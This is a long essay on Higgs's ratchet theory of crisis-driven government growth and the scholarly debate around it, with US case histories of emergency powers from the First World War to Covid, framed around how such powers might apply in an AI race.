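Higgs's *Crisis, bigger government, and ideological change* (1985) contains the most exact version of the model. Higgs imagines a perfect index of government power and plots its logarithm against time, so a straight line means a steady rate of growth. He then follows the line through a single crisis.

Before a crisis, government power grows slowly. In *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* (2009), written during the financial crisis, Higgs compares ordinary politics to a river jammed with logs, because almost every important proposal has organized opponents who can block or weaken it. Officials and interest groups keep drafting plans anyway and try to get the public used to them.

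The expansion begins when frightened people demand that the government do something, usually without a clear idea of what. Officials respond with plans they already have. Higgs describes the Patriot Act of 2001 as mostly a collection of provisions the Justice Department had long wanted. Groups that normally block each other's proposals let them through, and the president gains the most, because speed matters and a president can act alone.

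In the phase Higgs calls maturity, officials try to make the new measures work. They grant exceptions, placate the angriest losers and defend their budgets. The public adapts too. Higgs recalls that the young men he knew in the 1950s saw the draft much as they saw being hit by a drunk driver, as a bad thing that sometimes happens.

When the danger fades and people tire of the burden, the government gives up much of its crisis power, but not all of it. It then resumes growing at about the old rate, from a higher starting point.

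Higgs attaches four conditions to this picture. The rise in power and the later fall must both be large. The fall must stop above the level power would have reached by then without the crisis. Power must then stay above the path it would have followed without the crisis, either indefinitely or at least until the next crisis. He calls this last condition critical because if power eventually returns to that path, the episode was temporary, even if it took decades to fade.

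The index does not measure spending. Higgs distinguishes the resources a government uses, which he calls "big government", from the range of economic decisions it controls, which he calls "Big Government". A government can raise an army by paying enough to attract volunteers, which increases its size, or by drafting people, which increases its scope. In an encyclopedia entry for the economics website Econlib, he gives the example of the Social Security Act of 1935, which widened federal authority at once but took two decades to have a major effect on spending. A priority order for AI chips would be even harder to see in a budget, because the government might pay the ordinary price and the only visible effect would be delays for other customers.

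Higgs thinks governments like commands largely because the costs are hidden. Voters can add up their taxes, and support for even a popular war falls as taxes rise, but the people who bear the cost of a command may never learn its size. Higgs argues that a government could often get what it needs in an emergency by paying enough, contrary to the usual defense of commands, which is that markets move too slowly. He concedes that in a very large war the price might exceed anything the government could raise in taxes. AI chips are a good test of this argument because factories cannot quickly make many more of them. A priority order therefore mostly moves chips from one buyer to another, which a government could also do by outbidding everyone else.

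### What stops power from falling all the way

Some of the resistance comes from agencies and the firms that deal with them. A crisis creates what political scientists call iron triangles, each made up of a congressional committee, an agency and the businesses that profit from the agency's work. All three lose if the program ends, while the cost of keeping it is spread thinly over everyone else. Higgs adds that people fight harder to keep a benefit than to win it. An agency can also find a new purpose, as the War Finance Corporation did when it switched from funding war industries to farm exports after the First World War.

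Higgs doubts that organized interests alone explain why crisis powers last, though many writers give no other explanation. He argues that these interests cannot account for changes in constitutional law. He also argues that an ambitious politician could build a career on exposing privileges that the public resented, so if no politician does, he suspects that most people don't much mind them.

Court decisions last longer. Higgs ranks them as the most valuable gain from a crisis, ahead of new statutes, agencies, policies and appointments. In 1917 the Supreme Court upheld a law that had raised railway workers' pay to avert a national strike. It reasoned that an emergency does not create a power but may be a reason to use an existing one. The Court relied on that reasoning in 1934, when it let Minnesota delay mortgage foreclosures during the Depression.

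Precedent can also help end a power, because a ruling that ties the power to particular facts gives later judges a reason to withdraw it when those facts change. In 1921 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the opinion upholding emergency rent control in Washington. Three years later he wrote another, which held that such a law could stop operating once the emergency was over. The essay *Holmes on emergencies* treats the two opinions together and finds a consistent approach in his work.

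A statute can survive because nobody is using it. Repeal takes effort, and an unused law harms few people, so few demand its repeal. Congress gave the president control over gold and foreign exchange in 1917, for the war against Germany, and Franklin Roosevelt used the same provision to close the banks in March 1933. A study that counted only the powers in use during the 1920s would have missed that provision.

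Higgs thinks the most important cause is a change in what people believe government may do. Officials who run economic controls get better at it and remove some of the irritations. Critics who predicted tyranny lose credibility when elections take place on time and newspapers keep publishing. Some people find good careers in the new system. The public then resists less in the next crisis. Higgs admits that a crisis can also provoke a reaction against government, and leaves historians to find out which effect was larger.

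Beliefs also matter at the start of a crisis. In the 25th-anniversary edition of *Crisis and Leviathan* (2012), Higgs uses the depression of 1893 to 1896 as a counterexample to a simple link between crisis and government growth. Unemployment reached 18 percent, and marchers headed for Washington to demand relief. President Grover Cleveland refused it, opposed an income tax and kept the gold standard, and federal power did not grow sharply.

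Giving ideology a role makes the theory more realistic but harder to disprove. If government grows after a crisis, the theory's defenders can say that the prevailing ideology allowed it, and if government does not grow, they can say that ideology prevented it. Higgs expects ideology to show up in statistical tests as a residual, the part that measurable causes don't explain. A fair test would have to establish what people believed before looking at what the government did. He proposes something close to this, using private papers, committee hearings and debates.

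In *Endogenous Ratcheting* (2025), Mikayla Novak tries to connect the parts of the theory more closely. She argues that interests and beliefs reinforce each other, because people who gained privileges in a crisis defend them with moral arguments. She also asks how politics produces crises, whereas Higgs's original model starts with a crisis and traces its consequences. Her account would fit well with a developer that warned of national defeat, got first claim on electricity as a result, and then called that claim a patriotic necessity.

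Ryan Yonk and Alec Stamm have extended Higgs's model to two countries, using American and Chinese foreign policy since the 1970s. Each government's expansion alarms the other, so neither gets a quiet period in which it might scale back. This version of the model most closely resembles an AI race, though it is based on a single pair of countries. It also implies that an agreement between the two could allow both to give powers back.

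### The displacement effect in British spending

The economists Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman found a similar pattern a generation before Higgs. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), they traced British government spending from 9 percent of national product in 1890 to 37 percent in 1955. Most of the growth came in jumps. Spending rose sharply in each world war, then fell, but stayed well above its old level. They called this the displacement effect.

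In their explanation, voters may want more public services than they are willing to pay for, and in quiet times their dislike of taxes usually limits spending. A war makes voters accept tax rates that they would earlier have thought intolerable, and they go on accepting those rates afterwards. Peacock and Wiseman compare this to a saddle, which is harder to get onto a horse than to keep there. They also describe an "inspection effect", in which war draws attention to overlooked problems such as bad housing and poor health. War tends to move responsibilities from local to central government as well.

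Peacock and Wiseman found that government spending still rose in steps after they subtracted war pensions and interest on war debt, and then peacetime defense as well. They subtracted the pensions and interest because those costs alone might have explained why spending was higher after wars.

Peacock and Wiseman's account is more favorable to governments than Higgs's. If voters already wanted better hospitals and the war only made the taxes acceptable, the larger state met an existing demand. Spending figures can't show the growth in the scope of government that worries Higgs. Peacock and Wiseman did not think displacement must always be upward, although it had been in Britain.

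Peacock and Wiseman made a more damaging concession in the chapter *Determinants of Government Expenditure*. British spending was growing so fast just before the First World War that, at the same pace, it would have reached roughly its actual 1955 share of national product by that year even without any wars. They set this aside as "the world of 'might have been'" and said they had to deal with the facts. That was reasonable for explaining when spending rose, but it is not enough to support a claim that crises made government permanently larger, which depends on how large government would have been without them. *In war as well as in peace* raises a related objection, that displacement does not explain why spending also grows steadily in peacetime.

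### Four crises and the trend problem

Suppose government power starts at 100. Each crisis adds 60, and afterwards the government gives back three quarters of that, or 45, so its power ends up 15 higher each time.

| Crisis | Before | Peak | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 160 | 115 |
| Second | 115 | 175 | 130 |
| Third | 130 | 190 | 145 |
| Fourth | 145 | 205 | 160 |

The government gives back most of the power it takes in each of these crises, but its power still rises by 60 percent over the whole series.

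The total depends heavily on the assumption that none of the residue fades between crises. If half of the accumulated residue disappeared before each new crisis, power would stand at about 128 after the fourth and would never settle above 130, however many crises followed. Endless growth therefore requires the residue to last, as well as an incomplete retreat after each crisis.

Now suppose the four crises took place over forty years, in a country where power would have grown by a little under 1.2 percent a year without them. Power would have risen from 100 to 160 anyway, so the crises would have made the rise less steady but had no lasting effect. If power would otherwise have stayed at 100, their lasting effect is 60, and if it would have reached 130, their effect is 30. The table is the same in all three cases, so it cannot be used to determine which is true.

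Higgs recognizes this problem but adds that government's ordinary growth may itself depend on crises, because high wartime taxes got people used to the taxation that later paid for the welfare state. If so, subtracting the peacetime trend would understate the ratchet effect. But it is just as possible that a crisis only brings forward changes that were already coming.

Sweden shows how hard it is to settle the question with an example. In a discussion at Econlib (2014), the economist Tyler Cowen offered it as a country that acquired a big government without fighting in either world war. A participant replied that the effects of the crises still appear in the Swedish data, where the trend changed in the 1930s and government was only partly cut back after the Second World War. Sweden was neutral but surrounded by war, so it is a poor example of a country without a crisis. Another participant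 pointed out that shortly before the First World War, the United States authorized an income tax and Britain ended the House of Lords' permanent veto. Both changes made larger government possible, and neither was caused by a war.

It would count against Higgs's theory if countries that escaped a crisis ended up with much the same powers as similar countries that went through it. It would also count against the theory if the growth of government power slowed after a crisis until power returned to its old path, or if legislatures cut power below its earlier level about as often as they left it higher. If a government fully returned one particular power, that would not refute Higgs, because he expects governments to return most of them. If one power survived, that would not prove him right either, since the government might have acquired it anyway.

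In the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs responds to statistical critics by arguing that the most important legacies are institutional and ideological, and that no econometrician could extract them from a series of numbers. His example is the circle of officials who rose during the Second World War and shaped American foreign policy for decades. He may well be right about them, but his claim then requires a different kind of test, which is to follow particular powers and find out whether and why they ended.

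### The case for deference

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many civil libertarians used the ratchet effect as an argument against giving the executive more power. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule answered them in *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003), which defends what they call the accommodation view, that courts and legislatures should give the executive more freedom in an emergency than in normal times. The opposing view is that judges should apply the same rules in both, since those rules already let the government do more when its reasons are stronger.

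Posner and Vermeule accept that a president with more freedom may abuse it. But they think the danger of acting too slowly rises even more in wartime, so judges should then tolerate a risk of abuse that would be intolerable in peacetime. The executive also usually knows more about the threat than a court does. By the same reasoning, the case for deference weakens when the threat recedes, and judges can become stricter again. Their later book, *Terror in the Balance* (2007), applies the same weighing of harms and benefits to security policy generally.

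A ratchet effect would undermine this argument, because each temporary gain in security would permanently expand government power. But Posner and Vermeule say that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets power rise and then prevents it from falling. They also doubt the theory because it seems to require legislators to make the same mistake in every crisis. Sensible legislators who knew that temporary powers always became permanent would refuse to grant them, or would demand limits in advance.

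Posner and Vermeule think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of the presidency better than a series of emergencies does. They also point out that individual rights have grown, which would not have happened if every war had permanently reduced freedom. Americans have more freedom of speech today than in 1798, when Congress made it a crime to publish malicious attacks on the government, or in 1918, when a speech against the war could lead to prison. Posner and Vermeule also criticize the opposite theory, that each emergency ends in a permanent gain for liberty.

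Abraham Lincoln also argued that the military arrests of the Civil War would not cost Americans their liberties for good. In a remark quoted in *Executive Action*, the Washington Examiner's review of *Terror in the Balance*, he said he could no more imagine that than a sick man growing so fond of emetics that he kept taking them once he was well. The review adds that courts began striking down the Bush administration's detention practices within five years of the September 11 attacks.

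Even lasting change may be welcome. Mark Tushnet had replied, in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies* (2004), that politicians can exploit an emergency to pass policies they otherwise could not. Posner and Vermeule, in *Emergencies and Political Change* (2004), agree that emergencies widen what is politically possible, but ask why the results should be worse than usual. The Civil War led to the end of slavery, the Depression to Social Security and labor regulation, and the First World War to votes for women. Politicians also use tricks in quiet times, and citizens may pay closer attention in a crisis. In *Emergencies and Democratic Failure*, Posner and Vermeule argue that democracy is no more likely to fail during an emergency than at other times, and that courts are less able to correct such a failure during an emergency.

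With this reply, Posner and Vermeule concede that emergencies can change government permanently, since Higgs counts Social Security and labor regulation among the residue of crisis. They can still deny that there is a ratchet, because voters who keep a program they like are not trapped. The two sides disagree about whether a power survives because people who understand it still want it or because ending it is harder than starting it.

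### What the ratchet theorists can answer

The National Emergencies Act provides the kind of mechanism for making emergency powers last that Posner and Vermeule say is missing. Congress gave itself an easy way to end emergencies but lost it when the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes. An emergency can now outlast the majority's support without legislators being foolish or anyone panicking. Defenders of deference can say that most members of Congress have never tried to end most emergencies, which may mean that they approve. But members may also see no point in a vote they would lose to a veto.

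The growth of free speech is good evidence against the civil libertarians' version of the theory, but much weaker evidence against Higgs's version, which concerns authority over the economy. Americans can criticize a war far more freely than they could in 1918, but their government also has far more control over banks, wages and power plants. The powers most relevant to an AI race are economic. They let the government decide who gets chips, which power plants run and whom a developer must serve.

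For deference to fall along with the threat, someone outside the executive must also be able to tell that the threat has fallen. *Manufactured Emergencies*, an essay in the Yale Law Journal, argues that open-ended statutes and compliant judges let presidents win nearly every time, even when the emergency is false. A president whose claim is implausible then has a reason to lie about the emergency instead of backing down. Vermeule (2008) sets a fair standard for such cases. He writes that executives usually do gain authority in an emergency, and that the question is whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. With AI, secret evidence about China would make that hard to judge.

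### Breaking the law openly, or making emergencies short

Two other legal scholars accept that governments will need unusual powers and have tried to stop those powers from lasting.

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross proposes that officials who face a grave danger may act outside the law if they admit it openly and then ask the public to approve. Approval might come as a pardon, a jury's refusal to convict or an act of Congress protecting them from liability. Without it, they face the ordinary legal consequences. The risk of prison should discourage anyone who is not convinced the danger is real. In 1807, after a British warship fired on the American frigate *Chesapeake*, Thomas Jefferson similarly bought military supplies without an appropriation, told Congress afterwards and got its approval.

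Gross's proposal directly addresses two of the causes of incomplete retreat. It leaves no emergency statute for a later president to use, and no court has to stretch the Constitution to justify what happened. It does less about another cause, changed beliefs. *The Ethics of Emergency*, a Gifford lecture, opens with Machiavelli's warning that if a republic gets used to breaking its laws for good purposes, people will soon break them for bad ones. The public that has to approve the officials' actions may also be as frightened as the officials were.

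The idea suits a single urgent act, such as cutting power to a data center where an AI system is escaping control, but is much less suited to a race that lasts for years. Directing the supply of chips requires many companies to cooperate, and a supplier that broke its contracts to obey an unlawful order would lack the Defense Production Act's protection from lawsuits.

In *The Emergency Constitution*, Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposes keeping emergency powers inside the law but making them hard to prolong. He fears a cycle in which every terrorist attack brings more repressive laws, and thinks four or five attacks on the scale of September 11 could devastate civil liberties by 2050. Under his plan, the president could act alone for a week or two. A majority of Congress could then extend the emergency for two months. A second two-month extension would need 60 percent of the vote, a third 70 percent,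 and every later one 80 percent.

After about half a year, 21 senators or 88 representatives could therefore end an emergency by voting against its renewal, if every member voted. Present law requires two thirds of both houses to end one against the president's wishes. Ackerman's rule would also help when a competition has no clear end, because supporters would have to keep persuading larger majorities that it was still an emergency, and opponents would not have to prove that it was over.

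Ackerman's plan could let a minority end a power while the country still needed it, or demand favors for its votes. A government with a long-term problem can instead ask Congress for an ordinary law. But this exemption for ordinary laws is also the plan's main gap in the case of AI, because a rule about declared emergencies would not cover section 202(c) or most of the Defense Production Act.

Higgs suggests that every emergency measure should expire within about two years. But the Defense Production Act has been renewed many times, which suggests that an expiry date achieves little when renewal is easy. Ackerman's proposal to require a larger majority for each successive renewal addresses that problem better, although a Congress that wanted to keep a power could repeal the requirement.

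### Where the theories part

Argument alone can show that a ratchet effect is possible even among sensible people, and that a rise in government power over time does not prove one. It cannot establish whether governments keep any of the added power after a real crisis, or whether the public is better off if they do.

If Higgs is right, a power with organized beneficiaries and a difficult route to repeal should often outlast the danger that justified it. If Posner and Vermeule are right, powers should generally lapse as the danger passes, and any that remain should be ones an informed majority still finds useful. Crises with a clear end are therefore the best tests of these views, especially where somebody had a strong interest in keeping the power. The world wars provide many such cases.

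## US case histories: which crisis powers were given back

The US government took sweeping powers over the economy in both world wars, and each time some people wanted to keep them after the fighting stopped. Later crises had less definite endings. The important facts about each power are what the government took and why, when it gave the power up, and what remained. The simplest test of whether a power was fully given back is whether any law still grants it.

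### The First World War

By late 1917, loaded freight cars were backing up outside the eastern ports, and the Army, the Navy and the Allies were bidding against one another for the same steel. President Woodrow Wilson took over the railroads on December 28, using a clause in a 1916 army spending law. He relied on the War Industries Board to rank the competing orders by urgency and negotiate prices.

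The War Industries Board was weak at first, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Termination of the National Emergency's *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973). In the winter of 1917–18, Republicans in Congress demanded a war cabinet drawn from both parties. Wilson headed them off by proposing a law to give himself almost total economic power, and he let the board use that power before Congress had approved it. But he closed the board at the start of 1919, less than two months after the armistice, although some manufacturers wanted it to keep supporting prices. None of its legal powers outlasted it, though many of the people who had learned to run such an agency returned to Washington with Franklin Roosevelt in 1933.

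The railroads are a harder test, because well-organized groups wanted to keep federal control. William McAdoo, who ran the lines for the government, asked Congress for five more years, and the rail unions wanted the government to buy the lines outright. Both proposals failed, and the owners got their railroads back on March 1, 1920. The law that returned them also let federal regulators set minimum rates and approve mergers. It's hard to say how much the war contributed to these new powers, since the federal government had regulated rail rates since 1887 and had tightened the rules several times before 1917.

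The 1973 summary credits Wilson with returning most of the other powers. It says he gave up his wartime authority and asked Congress to repeal the emergency statutes, and that only a food-control measure and the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 remained. *A Brief History of Emergency Powers in the United States* (1974), a fuller account by Harold Relyea of the Library of Congress, was published by the same committee under its later name, the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers. It reports that Congress voted in the summer of 1920 to repeal sixty wartime laws, by 343 to 3 in the House and unanimously in the Senate, but Wilson pocket-vetoed the bill by leaving it unsigned after Congress had adjourned. Congress repealed most of the laws in March 1921, on the last full day of Wilson's term. The votes make this account more convincing and suggest that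 Congress was more eager than Wilson to end the wartime powers.

Congress repealed the harsher Sedition Act of 1918 within three years but kept the Espionage Act of 1917, which prosecutors still use against people who leak secrets.

The Trading with the Enemy Act turned out to matter most. In March 1933, when the United States was at peace and depositors were emptying the banks, Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under section 5(b) of the act, a wartime power over gold and foreign exchange. He had done something similar in early 1917 when, as assistant secretary of the Navy, he found an old statute that let Wilson arm merchant ships after senators blocked a bill to allow it.

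Congress approved the bank closure three days later and rewrote section 5(b) to cover any national emergency a president declared. The House debated the bill for 38 minutes with only one copy on the floor. Within weeks Roosevelt used the new wording to make people hand in their gold coins. Americans could not freely own gold again until the end of 1974.

The closure also worked. Most banks reopened within days, and people redeposited their money. A defender of standby powers could fairly say that a forgotten statute stopped a panic when there was no time to write a new one. But Congress had granted the power for use against Germany, and sixteen years later the government used a slightly reworded version to restrict Americans' private ownership of gold.

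### The Second World War

Congress gave Roosevelt broad control over industry in the First and Second War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942. Much of that authority lapsed after 1945 (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). In February 1947 Truman reported that he had removed the great majority of emergency controls over the economy, and he asked Congress to repeal some of the temporary statutes that remained (Truman, 1947, *Special Message to the Congress on Termination of Emergency and Wartime Powers*). But the emergencies Roosevelt had declared in 1939 and 1941 remained in effect until 1952.

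Price control reached further into daily life than any other wartime power. From early 1942 the Office of Price Administration set ceilings on most goods and rents, to keep war spending from driving up prices, and it rationed meat, sugar and gasoline. Polls in 1946 found that most Americans wanted to keep the ceilings for a while, but farmers and manufacturers wanted them gone. The law lapsed that June after Truman vetoed an extension he thought too weak to work, and Congress restored a weaker version of the controls in July. Ranchers then held back their cattle, and meat disappeared from shops just before the midterm elections. Truman lifted the controls on meat prices in October and on nearly everything else in November. Rent control lasted longer, and rules descended from it still cover some New York apartments.

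Price control ended early, which does not fit Higgs's theory, although the reason it ended fits quite well. Its benefits were spread thinly over every shopper, while its costs fell on industries with lobbyists. Concentrated interests like these can end a control, just as they protect a subsidy after a crisis.

Roosevelt also seized factories and mines where a strike or a stubborn employer threatened production. Congress wrote this power into law in June 1943. Roosevelt had vetoed the law because it also restricted strikes, but Congress overrode him. The government stretched the power to cover Montgomery Ward, a mail-order retailer, and in April 1944 soldiers carried its chairman out of his office. The power to make new seizures ended with the hostilities, and the government returned the last coal mines to their owners in June 1947. A year later, Congress put a narrower version in the new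 military draft law. That clause still lets a president order goods for the armed forces and take over a plant that refuses to supply them. Truman did not rely on it when he seized the steel mills in 1952, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

The internment of Japanese Americans shows how a power can remain in law after the government stops using it. In February 1942 Roosevelt signed an order that let the Army exclude anyone it chose from military areas. The Army removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them citizens, and the government held them in camps. Officials said they feared spying and sabotage, but they had very little evidence of either. The Army lifted the exclusion in January 1945, and the last camp closed in March 1946.

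But a statute still made it a crime to disobey a military exclusion order. The Senate special committee found that Congress had meant the statute only for World War II, but its text contained no such limit. In 1971 Congress repealed the Emergency Detention Act, a Cold War law for locking up suspected spies and saboteurs, but kept the older statute, which could have had much the same effect. Congress repealed that statute in 1976. The Supreme Court's 1944 decision upholding the exclusion lasted until the Court disowned it in 2018.

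### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is the nearest historical parallel to an AI race. Officials thought it could decide a war, and they knew a rival would try to build one. The Army ran the Manhattan Project under wartime authority, and when the war ended, Congress had to decide who would own what the project had produced.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 kept nearly all atomic work under government control. A new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, owned all the material that could fuel a bomb and the plants that made it. Private companies could work for the commission but could not enter the business themselves. The act also made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it, and a court could impose the death penalty for passing it on with intent to harm the United States. Most sharing with Britain stopped too, although British scientists had helped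 build the bomb. But Congress rejected a rival bill that would have left the armed forces with much more control.

Neither a sunset clause nor a yearly notice would have prevented this, because Congress made a wartime power a peacetime one through ordinary legislation, and it no longer depended on any emergency. It is also hard to call this a failure of the system, since Congress debated the bill for months and hardly anyone thought that private firms should sell bombs. Posner and Vermeule would say that an informed majority considered the power and decided to keep it.

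The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, only three years after the act. The US government had justified its control by the need to protect the American lead, but it did not relax that control when the lead was lost, because it was now in an arms race with a rival that had caught up.

Civilian uses eventually loosened the government's control of nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress let companies build and own reactors under license, partly because officials worried that other countries would otherwise get ahead in nuclear power. In 1964 it let them own the fuel too. The government kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons and its secrecy rules, which can apply to people who have never worked for it. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, although the writer said he had relied on public sources. The government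 dropped the case after another publication printed similar material.

The parallel with AI does not hold for ownership. In 1946 the government had paid for the plants and most of the research, so keeping them took little away from anyone. AI developers already own their models and sell them to the public. A similar law today would take valuable property from companies that could afford to fight it. It would also disrupt an existing civilian market, which nuclear power did not have until a decade after 1946. Pressure to loosen control would probably come sooner than it did for nuclear power, but agreement on how to separate military from civilian uses might take longer, if it came at all, because the same model can serve both.

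### Korea

Truman declared a national emergency on December 16, 1950, soon after China entered the Korean War. His proclamation described a threat that extended well beyond Korea. It said the forces of aggression sought "world conquest by communist imperialism" and warned that Americans stood to lose their freedom of worship and speech. The armistice of July 1953 stopped the fighting but could not end a threat that consisted of a rival's ambitions, and Truman's emergency stayed in force for another 25 years.

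By contrast, Congress let the harshest powers in the Defense Production Act (DPA) lapse. The act, passed that September, let the president requisition property, fix prices and wages, settle labor disputes, limit credit, put military orders first and finance new production. According to Neenan and Nicastro, the powers over prices, wages and labor disputes ended on April 30, 1953, and the powers to requisition property and control credit ended on June 30. The armistice came four weeks later, so these powers ended while Americans were still fighting. President Eisenhower disliked economic controls and had already begun to dismantle them.

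Congress renewed the rest of the act in 1953 and has kept renewing it. For almost forty years the Cold War was a reasonable excuse, because the danger that prompted the act remained. The period after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 is therefore a better test, and the act did not shrink. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending, Congress widened the meaning of "national defense" to include emergency preparedness in 1994, the protection and repair of infrastructure in 2003, and homeland security in 2009.

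Congress put $952 million into the Defense Production Act's fund in the ten years to 2019, and at least $4.4 billion in the next six years. In October 2026 the Trump administration said it would use the act's funding to increase refinery output and lower fuel prices, but experts doubted the plan would work, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

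In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) calls the act a general-purpose tool of presidential intervention in the economy. That seems a fair description of what it has become. Defenders can answer that Congress voted for each extension, and that both the Trump and Biden administrations used the act to prioritize vaccine contracts during the pandemic. Still, its history counts against the view that powers fade along with the danger, because the act's powers grew even as the danger faded.

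Congress can grant a power again after it has been returned. In 1970 it gave President Nixon authority over prices and wages, apparently expecting he would never use it. He froze both in August 1971. The controls ended in April 1974, and by then few people in business or the unions spoke well of them.

### The committee that found four emergencies

In 1971 Senator Charles Mathias proposed a study of what would happen if the emergency Truman had declared ended. The Vietnam War and the move into Cambodia had left many senators alarmed at how much a president could do alone. According to the final report of the Senate Special Committee on National Emergencies and Delegated Emergency Powers (1976), Truman's was the only emergency then known to be in force.

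The committee began work in January 1973 and soon found three more national emergencies still in effect. Roosevelt had declared one in March 1933 over the banking crisis. Nixon had declared the other two, in March 1970 over a postal strike that lasted about a week and in August 1971 over trade and the dollar. Most Americans alive in 1973 had spent their whole lives under at least one national emergency.

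Identifying the powers these emergencies made available took longer, because nobody in the government had a full list. Compiling one by hand would have meant reading 86 volumes of statutes, but the Air Force had put the US Code on computer tape at a base in Colorado. The committee's staff searched it for phrases such as "national emergency", "invasion" and "insurrection", which returned several thousand passages. Two teams went through these separately, discarded the trivial ones, combined their lists and checked the results against the original laws and committee reports. They found 470 provisions that gave the president special powers in an emergency.

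Together, the committee wrote, these provisions gave a president enough authority to rule the country "without reference to normal constitutional processes." A president could seize property, control transport and communications, restrict travel, and send troops abroad. But the committee was describing what a president could have done by using every provision at once, and by the committee's own account hundreds of them had gone unused.

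In 1939 the attorney general counted 99 grants of emergency power, a figure that Justice Robert Jackson cited in his opinion in the steel seizure case. A computer search in 1973 found 470. The increase is only rough evidence of a ratchet effect, because a lawyer's list and a computer search would not have counted the same things. The 470 also included provisions that Congress had merely rewritten since 1933.

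There is stronger evidence that presidents used old powers for new purposes. An 1861 law let the cavalry buy feed for its horses when Congress was out of session. Later presidents used it to pay for marines in Lebanon in 1958 and for troops in Southeast Asia. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson used section 5(b), the provision earlier used to close the banks, to restrict American companies' investments abroad.

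The committee did not blame presidents for any of this. Congress had handed over the powers itself, usually in a hurry and without an end date, because almost nobody expected the emergencies to last. The committee thought the country should keep a set of emergency powers ready, with a reliable way to end their use.

The National Emergencies Act (NEA) passed the House by 388 votes to 5. The committee's first bill would have ended every future emergency automatically after a set period, but a compromise with the Ford administration replaced that rule with a six-monthly review, which Congress later ignored. Agencies also told the committee that they had come to depend on some emergency laws for everyday business, so it agreed to exempt several. Congress ended the other powers that presidents held under the old emergencies, but only after two years, to give agencies time to ask for permanent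 laws instead.

Those powers lapsed in September 1978, so Congress has taken crisis powers back at least once. This happened 25 years after the Korean armistice and 45 years after the bank panic, and it took a disastrous war in Vietnam and the Watergate scandal to build support for it.

Section 5(b) was among the exempted laws. In 1977 Congress limited it to declared wars and passed IEEPA for other emergencies. Because IEEPA requires a foreign connection, no president could use it to make Americans surrender their gold.

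### Export controls: an emergency made by an expired law

Since the 1940s, the United States has required licenses to export certain goods with both civilian and military uses. The Export Administration Act of 1979 later provided the legal basis, but Congress repeatedly let it expire. Each time, the president declared a national emergency and kept the licensing system running under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

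The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists six of these declarations, in 1983, 1984, 1990, twice in 1994, and in August 2001. Their dates add up to about 28 years of emergency in the 35 years to August 2018. The last began when the act expired for good. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2017) describes the government still running the export control system under a declared emergency sixteen years later.

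*Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (Trump, 2025) repeated the original reason for the emergency, a threat "related to the expiration" of the 1979 act. Strictly speaking, the danger was that foreigners might buy sensitive goods without a license. But it arose because Congress had not renewed a law, not because of any event abroad, and Congress could have removed it at any time by passing one. Few legislators wanted the controls to disappear, but they disagreed about how strict a new law should be. While the emergency lasted, they did not have to settle the question.

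A sunset clause is supposed to force the legislature to decide whether to renew a power. That works only if the power ends on the expiry date, and here the president could use another statute to keep exercising it.

Congress passed a permanent law, the Export Control Reform Act, in August 2018, but the emergency continued. According to the 2025 notice, three sanctions provisions of the old act still depend on IEEPA. The U.S. House of Representatives (2026) recorded another yearly renewal under the same title in August 2026, 25 years after the declaration.

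In October 2022, the Commerce Department used the 2018 law to begin requiring licenses for selling the most advanced AI chips to China, so these controls do not depend on emergency powers today. But the agency that enforces them ran its licensing on emergency authority for most of a generation, and the permanent law largely confirmed the system already in place. People who favor the chip controls may be glad that the system lasted.

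### After September 11

President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, mainly to call up reservists and keep experienced people in uniform. Nine days later he declared another, under IEEPA, to freeze terrorists' money. President Trump renewed both in 2025. The Federal Register notice *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Certain Terrorist Attacks* (2025) still cites "the continuing and immediate threat of further attacks on the United States", the wording Bush used in 2001. Trump's notice on terrorist money, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Persons Who Commit* (2025), cites much the same threat.

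Trump also used the military emergency for another purpose in 2017, when he widened it so that the Air Force could recall retired pilots to ease a pilot shortage. The shortage was real, but airline hiring contributed more to it than terrorism did.

This crisis has no clear end date and may not be over. There has been no attack on the same scale since 2001, which could mean that the danger has receded or that the powers have worked. Someone who believes the powers have worked can keep renewing them indefinitely, because another year without such an attack would not count as evidence against that belief.

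Surveillance law had firmer limits. The Patriot Act of October 2001 made it easier for investigators to tap phones and demand records, and Congress set sixteen of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. The other two kept an end date and covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone. A third temporary power, dating from 2004, covered foreign suspects with no known link to a terrorist group.

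In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency had relied on the records provision to collect data on most Americans' phone calls. Congress banned the practice in 2015. The three powers lapsed in March 2020, when Congress failed to agree on a renewal. The House had passed a renewal bill that month, and the Senate passed an amended version in May, but Trump threatened a veto and House leaders withdrew it. Investigators could still use the powers in cases that had begun before the lapse.

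This return of power was narrow and largely accidental. It also depended on a leak, because before 2013 almost nobody in Congress was allowed to say publicly that the program existed, let alone argue that it went too far.

### Covid-19

The pandemic led to two main federal emergencies. The health secretary declared a public health emergency in January 2020, and Trump declared a national emergency in March. Together, they let the government waive rules for hospitals and health insurance, pay for remote medical visits and speed up its response in many smaller ways. The obvious reason for both was a new disease that was killing thousands of people a week by the end of March.

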